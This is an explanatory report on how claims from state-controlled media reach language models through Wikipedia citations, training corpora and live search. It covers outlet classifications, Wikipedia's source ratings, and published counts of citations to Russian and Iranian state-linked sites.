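# How state-controlled media reach language models through Wikipedia and other trusted references

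## State media, reference works and training data

State-controlled media, such as China's Xinhua and Russia's RT, are news outlets whose government controls their editorial line. Wikipedia's volunteer editors sometimes cite these outlets. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them on text from the public web, including Wikipedia. A claim from a government's news agency can therefore appear in a chatbot's answer even if the developer never decided to rely on that agency.

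In an invented example, the state news agency of a country called Karvania reports that the army retook the border town of Tolmesk on 3 May without civilian casualties. No foreign reporter was there. A Wikipedia editor writes "The army retook Tolmesk on 3 May without civilian casualties" and cites the agency in a footnote. Months later, an AI developer converts Wikipedia's articles to plain text, keeping the sentence but dropping the footnote. When a student asks a model trained on that text whether civilians died at Tolmesk, the model answers that none did.

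Nobody in this story has to have lied, perhaps not even the agency. A reader of the Wikipedia article could have checked the footnote to see who made the claim, but the student has no footnote to check. Source laundering is this loss of a claim's origin as it passes through a more trusted publication. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use the image of laundering to describe training on state media, which "severs information and opinion from their source". They liken the result to a covert information operation but say it can happen without anyone intending it.

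If the editor had begun the sentence with "According to the Karvanian state agency", the agency's name would have stayed in the text when the footnote was removed. Wikipedia editors call this kind of wording in-text attribution.

### Which outlets count as state-controlled

State Media Monitor, a project of a think tank called the Media and Journalism Research Center, rates state and public media in 170 countries every year. Its analysts judge each outlet on three criteria, with the tests laid out in State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix*:

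- **Funding.** The state is the predominant funder if its direct support comes to at least half of the annual budget. State advertising counts as support.
- **Ownership and governance.** The test is whether the government owns a majority of the outlet or appoints a majority of its board on political grounds.
- **Editorial control.** The question is whether journalists can decide on coverage independently. The analysts call this the hardest criterion to assess. They look for editorial statutes that actually bind management and for independent oversight, such as an ombudsman.

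The main criterion is editorial control, which separates captured and controlled outlets from independent ones. Funding and ownership mainly distinguish outlets within each group. *Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025), the project's global study, defines seven levels, listed here from least to most independent.

| Level | Funding and governance | Editorial line | An outlet at this level in 2025 |
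|---|---|---|---|
| State Controlled | The state funds and runs the outlet | Authorities impose or approve it | Xinhua (China) |
| Captured Public or State Managed | The state owns or manages the outlet | Authorities shape it through their hold on governance | Mening Yurtim (Uzbekistan) |
| Captured Private | A private owner depends on government contracts or advertising | Financial dependence compromises it | Azam Media (Tanzania) |
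| Independent State Funded and Managed | The state funds and manages the outlet | No direct interference, but independence is fragile | TVRI (Indonesia) |
| Independent State Funded | The state pays, but governance is independent | The outlet sets it; dependence on state money is a risk | Teleradio-Moldova |
| Independent State Managed | The state owns or governs the outlet, but most money comes from elsewhere | Authorities generally respect the outlet's autonomy | NHK (Japan) |
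| Independent Public | Funding and governance insulate the outlet from government | The outlet sets it | BBC (United Kingdom) |

Of the 606 outlets in the 2025 study, 392 were on the lowest level, 120 were on the two captured levels, and 94 were independent, with only 19 of those classed as Independent Public. The number of "state-controlled" outlets is therefore 392 or 512, depending on whether the captured ones count. There is a good case for counting them, since a government that decides what a privately owned paper prints controls its claims as much as if it owned the paper. Captured outlets are also the easiest to miss. State Media Monitor gives the example of Hungary, whose government reportedly controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation while officially owning none of them. A list based on ownership records would have missed them all.

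Public funding alone does not show that a state controls a media outlet. The definition in Media Manipulation Casebook's *State-controlled media* also considers editorial freedom, and it excludes both the BBC and Canada's CBC. When several British politicians called the BBC a "state broadcaster" during a row in 2023, the free-expression group Index on Censorship objected in *Repeat after me* (2023) that the label was wrong.

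The BBC's independence has limits. State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)*, a profile from September 2026, lists government powers over appointments, funding and the renewal of the charter, which expires at the end of 2027. The BBC also agrees the objectives of its World Service with the Foreign Secretary. But the charter guarantees editorial independence, and a household licence fee supplies about 65 percent of group income. The analysts kept the BBC on the top level through 2026, a year in which its director-general left after a controversy that included a misleading edit of a speech by Donald Trump. They do not consider a serious editorial failure proof of government control.

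Al Jazeera is a harder case. State Media Monitor put the Qatari network on its lowest level every year from 2022 to 2026. Its profile *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* reports that corporate filings show the Emir as full owner, that ministers appoint the board, and that the chairman is a member of the ruling family who also chairs Qatar's domestic state media company. Outside estimates put the state's share of funding above 90 percent, but the network publishes no accounts that could confirm this. Its reporters cover other governments aggressively and largely leave Qatar's own politics alone. The network denies that the government owns or controls it, and the profile notes that its English channel is often praised for its field reporting and investigations.

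The label also has political uses. In 2020 the US Justice Department declared Al Jazeera an agent of the Qatari government and ordered its social media arm to register as a foreign agent. According to an account published by Nieman Lab, lobbyists for the United Arab Emirates, a regional rival, had pressed for this for years.

Wikipedia's editors nevertheless treat Al Jazeera much like any other large news organisation. After a formal discussion in 2024, they rated it "generally reliable" on the perennial sources list, a table of reliability ratings for often-disputed sources. They add that most editors consider it biased on the Arab–Israeli conflict and on topics where the Qatari government has an interest, and its Arabic service more so than its English one. This can be consistent with State Media Monitor's assessment, because its analysts look at who controls the newsroom, while Wikipedia's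 editors look at whether the factual reporting is reliable.

The choice of which outlets to class as state-aligned greatly affects any count of how often chatbots cite them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reported in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that 57 percent of the chatbot answers it collected on three international conflicts cited "state-aligned propaganda". FDD left the BBC out of that class but included Al Jazeera, which was the most cited outlet in it. Following the Wikipedia editors' rating of Al Jazeera would give a lower figure for the same answers.

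Ratings also change. State Media Monitor rated the US Agency for Global Media, the federal agency that runs Voice of America, as independent from 2022 to 2024 and as State Controlled from 2025. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) bases the current rating on reported intervention in Voice of America's editorial decisions. In January 2026, for instance, the American broadcaster NPR reported that an executive had urged editors at the Persian service not to book guests who might criticise President Trump. There were doubts about the agency's independence before 2025 too. In Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025), a media researcher noted that the agency's outlets had to carry editorials the government required, but argued that their editorial safeguards still set them apart from state-controlled media.

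For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from public training corpora and gave each article its outlet's 2025 label. Under those labels, which reflect the new rating, 58.3 percent of the American pages in English came from controlled outlets. Under the previous year's labels, the figure would have been zero. A Voice of America article from 2015 thus counts as controlled because of what happened to the agency a decade later. Li and colleagues also applied the agency's label to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, but State Media Monitor now says these separately incorporated networks need their own assessments.

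Elsewhere, ratings have changed in both directions. In 2025 the analysts reclassified Poland's public television from captured to independent. Iran's ISNA news agency lost its independent rating the same year, and State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in the Middle East and North Africa* (2026) records the same change for Sky News Arabia in 2026. A count of citations to state outlets is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the list used to identify them.

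### How a model takes in text

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program feeds the model a huge body of text, called the pretraining corpus. The model predicts each token (a fragment of a word) from the tokens before it, and after each batch of predictions the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The model learns facts as a by-product. For example, a model trained on many sentences about Tolmesk will give a high probability to "without civilian casualties" after "The army retook Tolmesk". When training ends, only the weights remain, and they contain no index that links a statement to the page it came from.

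Developers then adjust the model's behaviour in post-training, partly with examples and ratings from people. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources for all this material: public internet text, data from partners, and whatever users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The datasets contain trillions of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. The company trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset, according to its *Approach to data and AI*. So if an editor corrects the Tolmesk sentence next week, the correction may reach the next generation, but it won't change the weights of a model that has already finished training.

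When a student asks a question, retrieval software turns it into a search, fetches some documents and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model uses the documents to write its answer, and the software can show links to them. None of this changes the model's weights. A page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon, and a page that disappears from the search index stops having any effect. The choice of search engine also matters. According to FDD, Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google's own index. FDD also notes that the answer and its citations may come from separate technologies, so a sentence with a link to an outlet did not necessarily come from that outlet.

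### Three routes from outlet to answer

The Karvanian agency's claim can reach the student by three different routes.

The opening example shows the encyclopedia route. An editor restates the agency's claim in Wikipedia's neutral voice, and the model trains on the editor's sentence. That sentence has neither the agency's web address nor its style, and it includes the agency's name only if the editor put it there.

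On the direct route, the agency's own report enters the corpus. The text may still carry a dateline or the agency's name, and a developer who wants to exclude the agency can look for its web domain. But much state text also appears on other sites. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from the public web archive Common Crawl, for long word sequences shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found over 3.1 million matching documents, only 12 percent of which came from a known government or news domain. A filter based on state outlets' domains would have missed the rest.

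Some sites exist largely to make such copies. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish, in many languages, material from Russian state media and from pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram. Valentin Châtelet of the Atlantic Council, whom FDD quotes, calls it an "information laundromat". State-affiliated sources include both sites like these and state-controlled outlets.

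The third route is live search, in which the chatbot retrieves the agency's report when the student asks. This route is the most visible, since the student may see a link with the agency's name on it. Live search can also overlap with the encyclopedia route. If the search retrieves the Wikipedia article instead, the student sees a link to Wikipedia and has to follow the article's footnote to find the agency.

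Most of the published evidence concerns the direct route and live search. Waight and colleagues trained a model on state news articles, Li and colleagues matched web domains in training corpora and ran retrieval tests, and FDD counted the links in chatbot answers. None of them traced a sentence from a state outlet through Wikipedia into a model. Their results show that state text can change a model's answers, which makes the encyclopedia route plausible, but they don't measure its size. It may well be small in raw volume, since the documents that Waight and colleagues matched in Chinese outnumbered those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. If the encyclopedia route matters, it is because developers and readers trust Wikipedia more than an average web page, and because a filter that removes every page of the Karvanian agency doesn't remove the Wikipedia sentence.

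### State sources, false claims and covert editing

A claim from a state outlet may be true. State agencies report football results, earthquakes and ministerial appointments, and they may be the only published source for a decree or an official casualty figure. Wikipedia's editors allow for this by rating some outlets topic by topic. They consider the Saudi-owned channel Al Arabiya usable on subjects unrelated to the Saudi government. They reached no consensus on Turkey's Anadolu Agency for general topics, but rate it "generally unreliable" for controversial topics and international politics.

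Wikipedia's essay *State media and Wikipedia*, which is advice, not policy, confirms that the encyclopedia has no blanket ban on such sources. It recommends in-text attribution, and caution where a state outlet is the only source for a claim. The Tolmesk sentence would meet neither recommendation, though it could still be correct.

A count of state sources therefore does not measure how many errors there are. Li and colleagues decline to judge whether the outlets in their dataset are truthful. FDD calls everything in its state-aligned class propaganda, regardless of what the article reported, although its researchers found that the chatbots' answers were often more balanced than the pages they linked to. Waight and colleagues write "state-coordinated media" instead of "propaganda" because people use the latter term as a political weapon.

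The origin of a statement still matters even when the statement is accurate. An outlet can mislead through what it leaves out, as with Al Jazeera's restraint about Qatar, and readers can allow for that only if they know the source.

Citing a state outlet is also different from a state secretly editing Wikipedia. The editor in the example was a volunteer acting in good faith, and the footnote was visible to everyone. In covert editing, people working for a government change articles while hiding whom they work for, and they may cite respectable sources. The two are easy to confuse. University of Geneva's *Wikipedia as a Reliable Information Source*, which compares the Chinese and English editions, mentions a suspected Chinese government strategy to influence respected platforms and, shortly afterwards, the Chinese edition's frequent citation of Huanqiu, a Chinese tabloid. But the same passage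 also attributes that edition's weak references to the Epoch Times, an outlet hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, so poor sourcing can evidently arise without the Chinese government's involvement.

Covert editing is also harder to prove than the citation of state media. An investigator has to establish who is behind an account, which is difficult and often impossible from outside. Citations are public, so anyone with a list of state-controlled outlets and a copy of the encyclopedia can count them.

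## How a state outlet's claim becomes a sentence in Wikipedia

The editor who added the Tolmesk sentence did not need anyone's approval, because changes to most Wikipedia articles appear as soon as they are saved. Other volunteers check a change afterwards, if they notice it. They judge it by the verifiability policy, under which articles should rest on reliable published sources. Even an editor who saw the fighting in Tolmesk would need to cite a published source, such as a news report, rather than rely on memory.

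Any dispute about the sentence therefore becomes a dispute about whether the Karvanian agency is reliable on casualties in its own government's war.

### How editors rate an outlet

Editors first argue on the article's talk page. If they can't agree, one of them can take the matter to Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum. Editors who post there are asked to give the source, the article and the claim together, since an outlet can be reliable for a football result but not for a death toll.

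When the same outlet keeps coming up, an editor may open a request for comment. This is a formal discussion, usually with four options that run from "generally reliable" to "deprecate", and at the end another editor writes a summary of what the participants agreed. The result goes onto the perennial sources list. According to Wikipedia's own article about it, *Perennial sources list*, the list dates from 2018 and has five ratings:

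- Generally reliable: editors may normally cite the outlet for facts.
- No consensus, unclear, or additional considerations apply: it depends on the subject and the claim.
- Generally unreliable: editors should normally not cite the outlet, and never for information about a living person.
- Deprecated: the rules generally prohibit citing the outlet, with narrow exceptions such as uncontroversial statements about itself.
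- Blacklisted: software refuses links to the site, usually because people have spammed them.

The result of a request for comment stands until a newer one overturns it. An entry gets a "stale" mark after four calendar years without discussion, but editors should keep applying its rating unless something has changed. By early 2026, RT, Sputnik, Press TV and Global Times all had that mark on Wikipedia's deprecated sources page.

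The table below takes the deprecated outlets from that page and the others from Wikipedia's perennial sources list as it stood in mid-2025.

| Outlet | Rating | Decided | Editors' reasons and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT (Russia) | Deprecated | 2020 | Publishes false or fabricated information |
| Sputnik (Russia) | Deprecated | 2020 | Publishes false or fabricated information |
| TASS (Russia) | Generally unreliable | 2022 | Reliable for quoting the Kremlin and pro-Kremlin politicians |
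| Xinhua (China) | No single rating | 2020 | Usable for official positions, and for facts where the government has no motive to mislead |
| CGTN (China) | Deprecated | 2020 | False information; some editors also object to its broadcasts of forced confessions |
| Global Times (China) | Deprecated | 2020 | Propaganda and conspiracy theories |
| Press TV (Iran) | Deprecated | 2020 | Disinformation, including Holocaust denial |
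| Tasnim (Iran) | Deprecated | 2024 | Propaganda and conspiracy theories from an outlet under the Revolutionary Guards |
| Fars (Iran) | Not deprecated | – | – |
| Anadolu (Turkey) | No consensus; generally unreliable on controversial topics and international politics | 2019 | Many describe it as a government mouthpiece |
| Al Jazeera (Qatar) | Generally reliable | 2024 | Biased where Qatar's government has an interest |

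The ratings only loosely track who controls an outlet. State Media Monitor's *Fars News Agency* describes Fars and Tasnim as the two main news agencies aligned with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but Wikipedia's editors have deprecated only Tasnim. Editors consider outlets one at a time, when somebody makes a proposal, so Fars's absence from the deprecated list does not mean they have endorsed it.

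Wikipedia's editors can also rate parts of the same organisation differently. The deprecation of CGTN, the international arm of China Central Television (CCTV), does not cover CCTV's other channels. Editors deprecated the US Office of Cuba Broadcasting in 2024 for propaganda and unsubstantiated reports, while Wikipedia's perennial sources list rated Voice of America, part of the same federal agency, generally reliable. The latest discussion of Voice of America on that list dates from 2024, before the reported interference in its newsroom.

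### What software enforces

Suppose editors had deprecated the Karvanian agency. If someone then cited it without an account, or from an account less than seven days old, a program called XLinkBot would normally undo the edit. Someone with an older account would see a warning from an edit filter, but could dismiss it and save the citation. The filter would tag the edit so that others could find it.

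Only the spam blacklist stops an editor from saving a link, and none of the deprecated outlets in the table is on it. NewsFront and SouthFront, two sites that editors consider outlets for Russian propaganda, are on it because of persistent abuse. The Russian news site Lenta.ru is also on it, for articles published since a mass dismissal of its staff in March 2014. An editor can therefore save a link to RT but not one to NewsFront. The blacklist mainly exists to deal with spamming, so this difference doesn't mean that editors trust RT more.

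Deprecating a source doesn't automatically delete older citations to it. Under the guidance, editors should review each one separately. Many do disappear. According to *Perennial sources list*, a 2023 conference paper by Baigutanova and colleagues found that the median lifespan of a citation fell by over two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source. Some of that drop may have happened anyway, because editors tend to deprecate sources they already distrust.

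All these checks work on web addresses and accounts, so they cannot establish whether the cited page supports the sentence or whether the sentence names the outlet. The ratings for TASS and Xinhua, which editors have not deprecated, set conditions on subject matter and wording that only a person can apply.

### When editors may cite a state outlet

Wikipedia editors most clearly accept state outlets as sources for a government's own position. They accept TASS for statements by the Russian state and Xinhua for the views of the Chinese government. Even Telesur, the Venezuelan network they deprecated in 2019, may serve as a primary source for its government's views. A Wikipedia sentence can therefore accurately report a Kremlin statement that is false.

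Editors can also cite some outlets for uncontested facts. The Xinhua entry records a consensus that the agency is generally reliable except where the Chinese government may have reason to use it for propaganda or disinformation. An editor could probably cite it for the opening of a railway station, but could not cite its reporting on Xinjiang. In less clear cases, the editor has to guess what the government cares about. Even a harvest figure might be misreported if the ministry missed its target.

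Wikipedia has no general rule requiring in-text attribution just because a state controls the outlet. Its essay on state media only advises it, and the firmer instructions are in the entries for particular outlets on its perennial sources list. Xinhua's entry advises editors to look for a better source first, and ends with "use inline attribution if you must use Xinhua". The list also recommends attribution for Al Arabiya's and Arab News's coverage of Saudi politics, and records a consensus for attributing contentious claims from Asian News International, an agency that editors consider biased towards the Indian government.

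If the Karvanian agency had Xinhua's rating, the editor would have to look for an independent source on casualties or, if there was none, begin the sentence with "According to the Karvanian state agency". If it had TASS's rating, the editor could safely use it only to record what a ministry had said. If nobody had ever disputed the agency, it would have no rating, and the editor would have only the general policy to follow.

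An article can attribute every claim and still give a state source too much space. If ten sentences all begin "According to the Karvanian state agency", the article is still the agency's account of the war, so the essay also warns against giving state sources undue weight.

### Where state claims get through

The simplest way to get around a source's rating is to republish its stories at another web address. A site in the Pravda network can carry an RT story under its own domain, and a filter that looks for RT's domain will not match it. According to several entries on the perennial sources list, including the one for Yahoo News, editors should judge a syndicated story by its original publisher. Yahoo prints that publisher's name at the top, but if a republisher removes the name, editors don't know whose rating to check.

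Respectable outlets can also pass on a claim. In a May 2023 discussion on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, one editor explained that "we ascribe reliability to the source you are citing", so a BBC report counts as a BBC report even if an unreliable paper printed the same thing. Another participant worried about quotations that a deprecated paper might have made up. The first editor's rule makes sense if the BBC has checked the claim, but if a reporter has only relayed it, citing the BBC makes the claim look better sourced without adding any evidence.

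Another thread on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard was about a fake Russian story that President Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a villa in Egypt. Most of the outlets that spread it already had poor ratings. The exception was Middle East Monitor, which Wikipedia articles cite widely, so an editor who found the story there would have had no poor rating to go by.

Attribution can also disappear after an editor has added it. Someone tidying the article may cut "According to the Karvanian state agency" to save space. The footnote and its link stay the same, so the edit triggers no source filter. How often this happens is unknown, but a complaint on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard describes a roughly similar sequence of edits. An editor deleted some exceptional claims that came from CCTV, and another edit restored them. Because the claims concerned living people, an editor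 then added what the complaint calls "inline citations" to CCTV, apparently meaning words that named the broadcaster. A further edit removed these but left the claims in the article. The person complaining also believed that the 2020 decision on CGTN more or less covered CCTV, but the current entry for CGTN rules this out.

An editor can replace a sound citation with a state outlet's report of the same fact, written with a different slant. The Jerusalem Post, which counted 78,665 citations of Iranian outlets across four language editions of Wikipedia, calls this citation swapping. The sentence may stay the same at first, but later edits can bring its wording closer to the new source, for example by changing "regime" to "government". The newspaper doesn't name an article where this happened. It attributes the practice to Iran-linked editors, and its evidence of coordination includes a cluster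 of suspicious edits during working hours in Tehran. The timing is weak evidence, since ordinary Iranian volunteers are awake during those hours too.

The English edition's source ratings apply only to that edition, and translation moves text between editions with different rules. According to *Perennial sources list*, the Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media. The Jerusalem Post reports that Persian Wikipedia's editors treat Fars and the state agency IRNA as ordinary mainstream sources. In 2022 the East StratCom Task Force, a European Union unit that tracks Russian disinformation, found that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions cited sites that the English edition had blacklisted.

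When someone translates a Persian article into English, the Persian footnotes may come with it. The English edition's filter can warn the translator about Tasnim, but it has no deprecation warning for Fars. When someone translates an article out of English, the English edition's warnings no longer apply, so a later editor can add sources that English editors would have challenged.

Circular citation is harder to undo than any of these. Suppose a foreign newspaper needs background on the Karvanian war and takes the Tolmesk sentence from Wikipedia without saying so. A year later, a conscientious editor who doesn't want to cite a state agency replaces it in the footnote with the newspaper. The sentence now seems to have independent confirmation, even though the newspaper's only source for it was Wikipedia.

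Wikipedia editors may not cite Wikipedia itself, its other language editions or sites that copy it. They have flagged some of these sites on the perennial sources list, including the film database AllMovie since 2024. Copies are easy to spot because the text is identical. When a newspaper has paraphrased a single line from Wikipedia, the main clue is that the line appears in the article's edit history before the newspaper printed its version, but an editor has to think to check.

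### Editors on the Russia–Ukraine war

*Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) is based on interviews, held between October 2023 and January 2024, with 13 experienced editors of English-language articles about the war. Ten came from a shortlist of editors who had stayed constructively involved with the main invasion article or related ones, and they recommended the other three. The paper makes only limited claims about how representative the group is.

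Many of the editors credited the near-ban on Russian state media with keeping the Russian government's account out of the articles. One said that all sources are biased, so editors ask how often a source tells "outrageous lies". The editor added that Russia had outlawed calling the fighting a "war" or "invasion", which made its state media hard to use in an article about an invasion. Kurek and colleagues write that RT, Sputnik and TASS all had poor ratings before February 2022. But the perennial sources list dates the TASS rating to a 2022 discussion and shows that editors had found its reliability unclear in 2019, so the ban may have been less complete when the invasion began than the study implies.

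Excluding state outlets as sources did not stop people who believed them from editing Wikipedia. The interviewees saw no conclusive evidence of a state operation, and many thought the pro-Russian editors were more likely private individuals who got their news from state media. Newcomers who asked for changes on talk pages often linked to those outlets, and regular editors could dismiss such requests quickly. Experienced pro-Russian editors were harder to deal with because they knew the policies and their accounts could edit protected articles. One wrote a series of articles about minor battles, and an interviewee who tried to repair them had to open every source and often found that it did not support the text. Another interviewee advised readers that a sentence with six references has usually been disputed and may be wrong.

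Government text can also enter Wikipedia without passing through a state outlet. An editor who had worked on articles about Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory contested by Armenia and Azerbaijan, recalled in an interview that pro-Azerbaijani accounts had pasted in wording from government press releases. The editor was certain that state actors had taken part there, but much less sure about Russia.

The study documents one short article, "Alley of Angels", about a war monument in Russian-occupied Donetsk. A pro-Russian editor created it with three sentences and no citations, and it claimed that the Ukrainian military had killed over 500 children. Editors approved its deletion in October 2022, but someone created it again in November. In December, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations told a Security Council briefing that the deletion showed the West concealing the truth about the war, and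 unregistered users then complained on the talk page. Editors finally removed the article in February 2023, about four months after they first approved its deletion, even though it had no sources. A single sentence with a real footnote in a legitimate article is much less conspicuous than an unsourced page.

Strict sourcing also has drawbacks. After Russia announced in September 2022 that it had annexed the Donetsk region, an editor asked for the summary box of the article on the city of Donetsk to show Russia as the country in actual control and Ukraine as the legal one. A pro-Ukrainian editor blocked the change, arguing in part that no reliable source supported it. An administrator told the researchers that this editor had dismissed Russian sources in advance and forgotten that Wikipedia is there to inform people. The ratings would have allowed editors to cite a TASS report as evidence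 of what Russia claimed. Another interviewee complained that Wikipedia could not report Ukrainian failures until Western media did, and that Western media were reluctant to do so.

Six interviewees thought Wikipedia had coped reasonably well overall, three were lukewarm and three were mostly negative. The last, an administrator, had no settled view.

### The case for Wikipedia's process

Wikipedia's editors decide in public how to treat a source. Anyone can read the arguments that led to RT's deprecation and open a new discussion to overturn it. Omer Benjakob wrote in Haaretz in 2020 that the perennial sources list made Wikipedia more transparent than any social media platform and a better model for fighting disinformation. Similarly, an administrator whom Kurek and colleagues interviewed said that social media companies decide from the top down and don't have to explain themselves, whereas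 Wikipedia's editors write and apply their own rules.

Article histories are also public. A reader who doubted the Tolmesk sentence could find out who wrote it, whether it once named the agency, and which edit removed the name or changed the footnote. Few newspapers let readers trace the changes to an old story this way.

Correction can also be fast. Administrators restricted the article on the 2022 invasion of Ukraine within 12 hours of its creation, so that only accounts with more than 500 edits and 30 days on the site could edit it. In October 2022 editors extended that limit to every article about the war. Dammak and Lemmerich, as summarised by Kurek and colleagues, found that editors undid a larger share of one another's edits in the English, Russian and Ukrainian editions after the invasion, and that the share returned to normal within two weeks.

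Critics reply that nobody knows who the volunteers are or how they are vetted. Some editors have complaints too. One objected on Wikipedia's perennial sources talk page that the list is unmanageably long and that some ratings rest on discussions that are more than ten years old or had few participants.

The larger difficulty is that many articles get little attention from editors. Earlier research that Kurek and colleagues cite found that articles become more neutral as more people edit them. The main article on the invasion had over 50 million views in 2022, and its many editors soon noticed a bad source. But an administrator in the study estimated that only dozens of articles on the topic were on many editors' watch lists, which alert them to changes, and that hundreds of thousands were on none. An article about a border town like Tolmesk would probably be on none, and a state agency's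 report may be the only source for it.

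## How many Wikipedia citations lead to state outlets

To count Wikipedia's citations of state outlets, a researcher first lists the outlets' web domains. For the Karvanian agency, the list would have one domain. The researcher then uses Wikipedia's API, an interface that lets programs query the encyclopedia, to find every page that links to that domain. The results would include the Tolmesk article because of its footnote.

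This kind of search finds every link on a page, including those in an "External links" section that support no particular sentence. It misses citations that have no link, such as a reference to a printed newspaper. In *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*, Yang and Colavizza (2022) found no web address in about 15 percent of 29.3 million citations from the English edition of May 2020.

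The published counts cover different outlets, languages and dates, so they can't be meaningfully added together. None comes close to covering the 392 outlets that State Media Monitor placed at its lowest level in 2025.

### Links to pro-Kremlin sites

In 2022, the EU's East StratCom Task Force published an early count, *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles*, on its website EUvsDisinfo. It covers four outlets that the US Treasury had sanctioned: SouthFront, NewsFront, InfoRos and the Strategic Culture Foundation. The researchers used Wikipedia's own search, three other search engines and two databases of web links to look for articles that linked to these outlets, then checked the articles' edit histories to see when each link was added or removed.

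In late 2021, at least 625 articles linked to one or more of the four outlets, and at least 690 had done so at some point. More than half of the articles referred to SouthFront. The Russian edition had 136 of them, the Arabic 70, the Spanish 52, the Portuguese 45 and the Vietnamese 32. The English edition once had many too, but its editors removed most of the links after one editor proposed a ban on SouthFront and NewsFront in December 2019.

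The articles had a combined 88,000 views a day, but that figure overstates how many readers could have come across the links, because some of the articles no longer had any. Of the 18 articles with more than 1,000 daily views, only five still contained a link. The most viewed of these was the English article on Iran, which cited Strategic Culture's republication of a press release from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body. EUvsDisinfo considered this a valid reference for the information it supported. The researchers checked when editors had added the links and what else the main contributors had edited, and saw no sign of deliberate manipulation.

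The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finland-based group CheckFirst later used Wikipedia's API to make a similar count for the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, published in March 2025, reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions. The Russian edition had 922 links, the Ukrainian 580 and the English 133. No other edition with a published figure had more than 28.

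Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, which DFRLab considers the first version of the network. Its name doesn't suggest propaganda, so an editor looking for local news from Crimea could easily have taken it for an ordinary regional site.

The subjects of the pages help explain the high Ukrainian figure. According to DFRLab, the Ukrainian material shifted after February 2022 towards Russian military losses, including casualties and losses by particular units, and openly used words such as "invasion". An editor recording these losses has a good reason to cite a pro-Russian site, because its report of a Russian officer's death is hard to dismiss as Ukrainian propaganda. DFRLab has also used obituaries from local Telegram channels to estimate Russian deaths. The links send readers to the network, but they don't show that Ukrainian Wikipedia had adopted the network's version of the war.

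DFRLab also leaves unclear how much of the Ukrainian material concerned the war. It says the material concentrated strongly on the war, but puts the share of "explicit invasion-related content" at only 6.9 percent, compared with 3.9 percent in Russian. Both statements can be true only if that category is defined very narrowly.

DFRLab sees signs of strategy and coordination in these data because activity peaked in certain months and biographies of the same people cited the network in several languages. But an editor who translated a biography and kept its footnotes would produce the same overlap between languages, and DFRLab doesn't report who added the links. EUvsDisinfo examined the main contributors, so its evidence about intent is better, although it concerns other sites.

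DFRLab also reports that the posting of links to the network has grown exponentially since February 2022. Some growth is likely, since the network itself expanded. But a search of current pages misses links that editors have removed, and older links have had more time to be removed. Dating only the surviving links would therefore make the growth look steeper than it was.

CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network*, a summary of the same research, describes the result as pollution of Wikipedia. It calls on the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the encyclopedia, to make sure nobody uses its sites to spread disinformation. Neither publication compares the 1,907 links with the total number of citations in the 44 editions.

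### Links to Iranian outlets

The Jerusalem Post counted 78,665 links to 21 Iranian domains, also using Wikipedia's API. That is about 40 times the previous count. The Persian edition has 52,989 of the links, the English 17,557, the Arabic 7,341 and the Spanish 778.

The newspaper compiled its list of 21 domains from American and European sanctions lists, academic work and discussions on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard. It then checked that the Revolutionary Guards (IRGC) or the state broadcaster ran each outlet, or that another state body controlled its editorial line, but it describes the links as "IRGC-linked". That label suits Fars and Tasnim better than IRNA, the government's own agency, or ISNA, which State Media Monitor rated as independent until 2025. Including ISNA matters for the total because it was the second most cited outlet in English and one of the top two in Persian.

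The article also puts the total at 157,330 when it includes links that editors have since deleted, and at up to 275,327 when it adds "indirect influence", meaning Wikipedia articles that adopt an outlet's framing without citing it. The first number is exactly twice 78,665, and the second is 3.5 times 78,665, rounded down. The newspaper doesn't say where either multiplier comes from.

EUvsDisinfo's figures allow a rough check on the first multiplier. Its researchers read edit histories and found that 690 articles had at some point linked to the four outlets they studied and 625 still did, which would make the multiplier 1.1. That is probably too low, since ordinary search tools tend to miss articles whose links have been removed. The multiplier for Iranian outlets could be 2, but The Jerusalem Post doesn't appear to have measured it. The 3.5 figure can't be checked without a definition of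 what counts as one case of indirect influence.

In a Daily Mail article, Ashley Rindsberg, a journalist who investigates manipulation of Wikipedia, put the number of Wikipedia citations of Iranian state outlets at 29,000. The Jerusalem Post did its own count to verify this figure and to add three more languages to what it describes as English-only data. It found 17,557 citations in English, 39 percent fewer than Rindsberg. He may have used a longer list of domains or counted links differently, but the newspaper doesn't discuss the gap. Its result supports his claim that there are many such citations but does not confirm his number.

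The English articles with the most links to the 21 domains are a mixed group:

- "List of military equipment manufactured in Iran" has 156.
- "COVID-19 pandemic in Iran" has 75.
- The article on the actor Shahab Hosseini has 73.
- The article on the 2023–24 season of the Persian Gulf Pro League, Iran's top football division, has 66.

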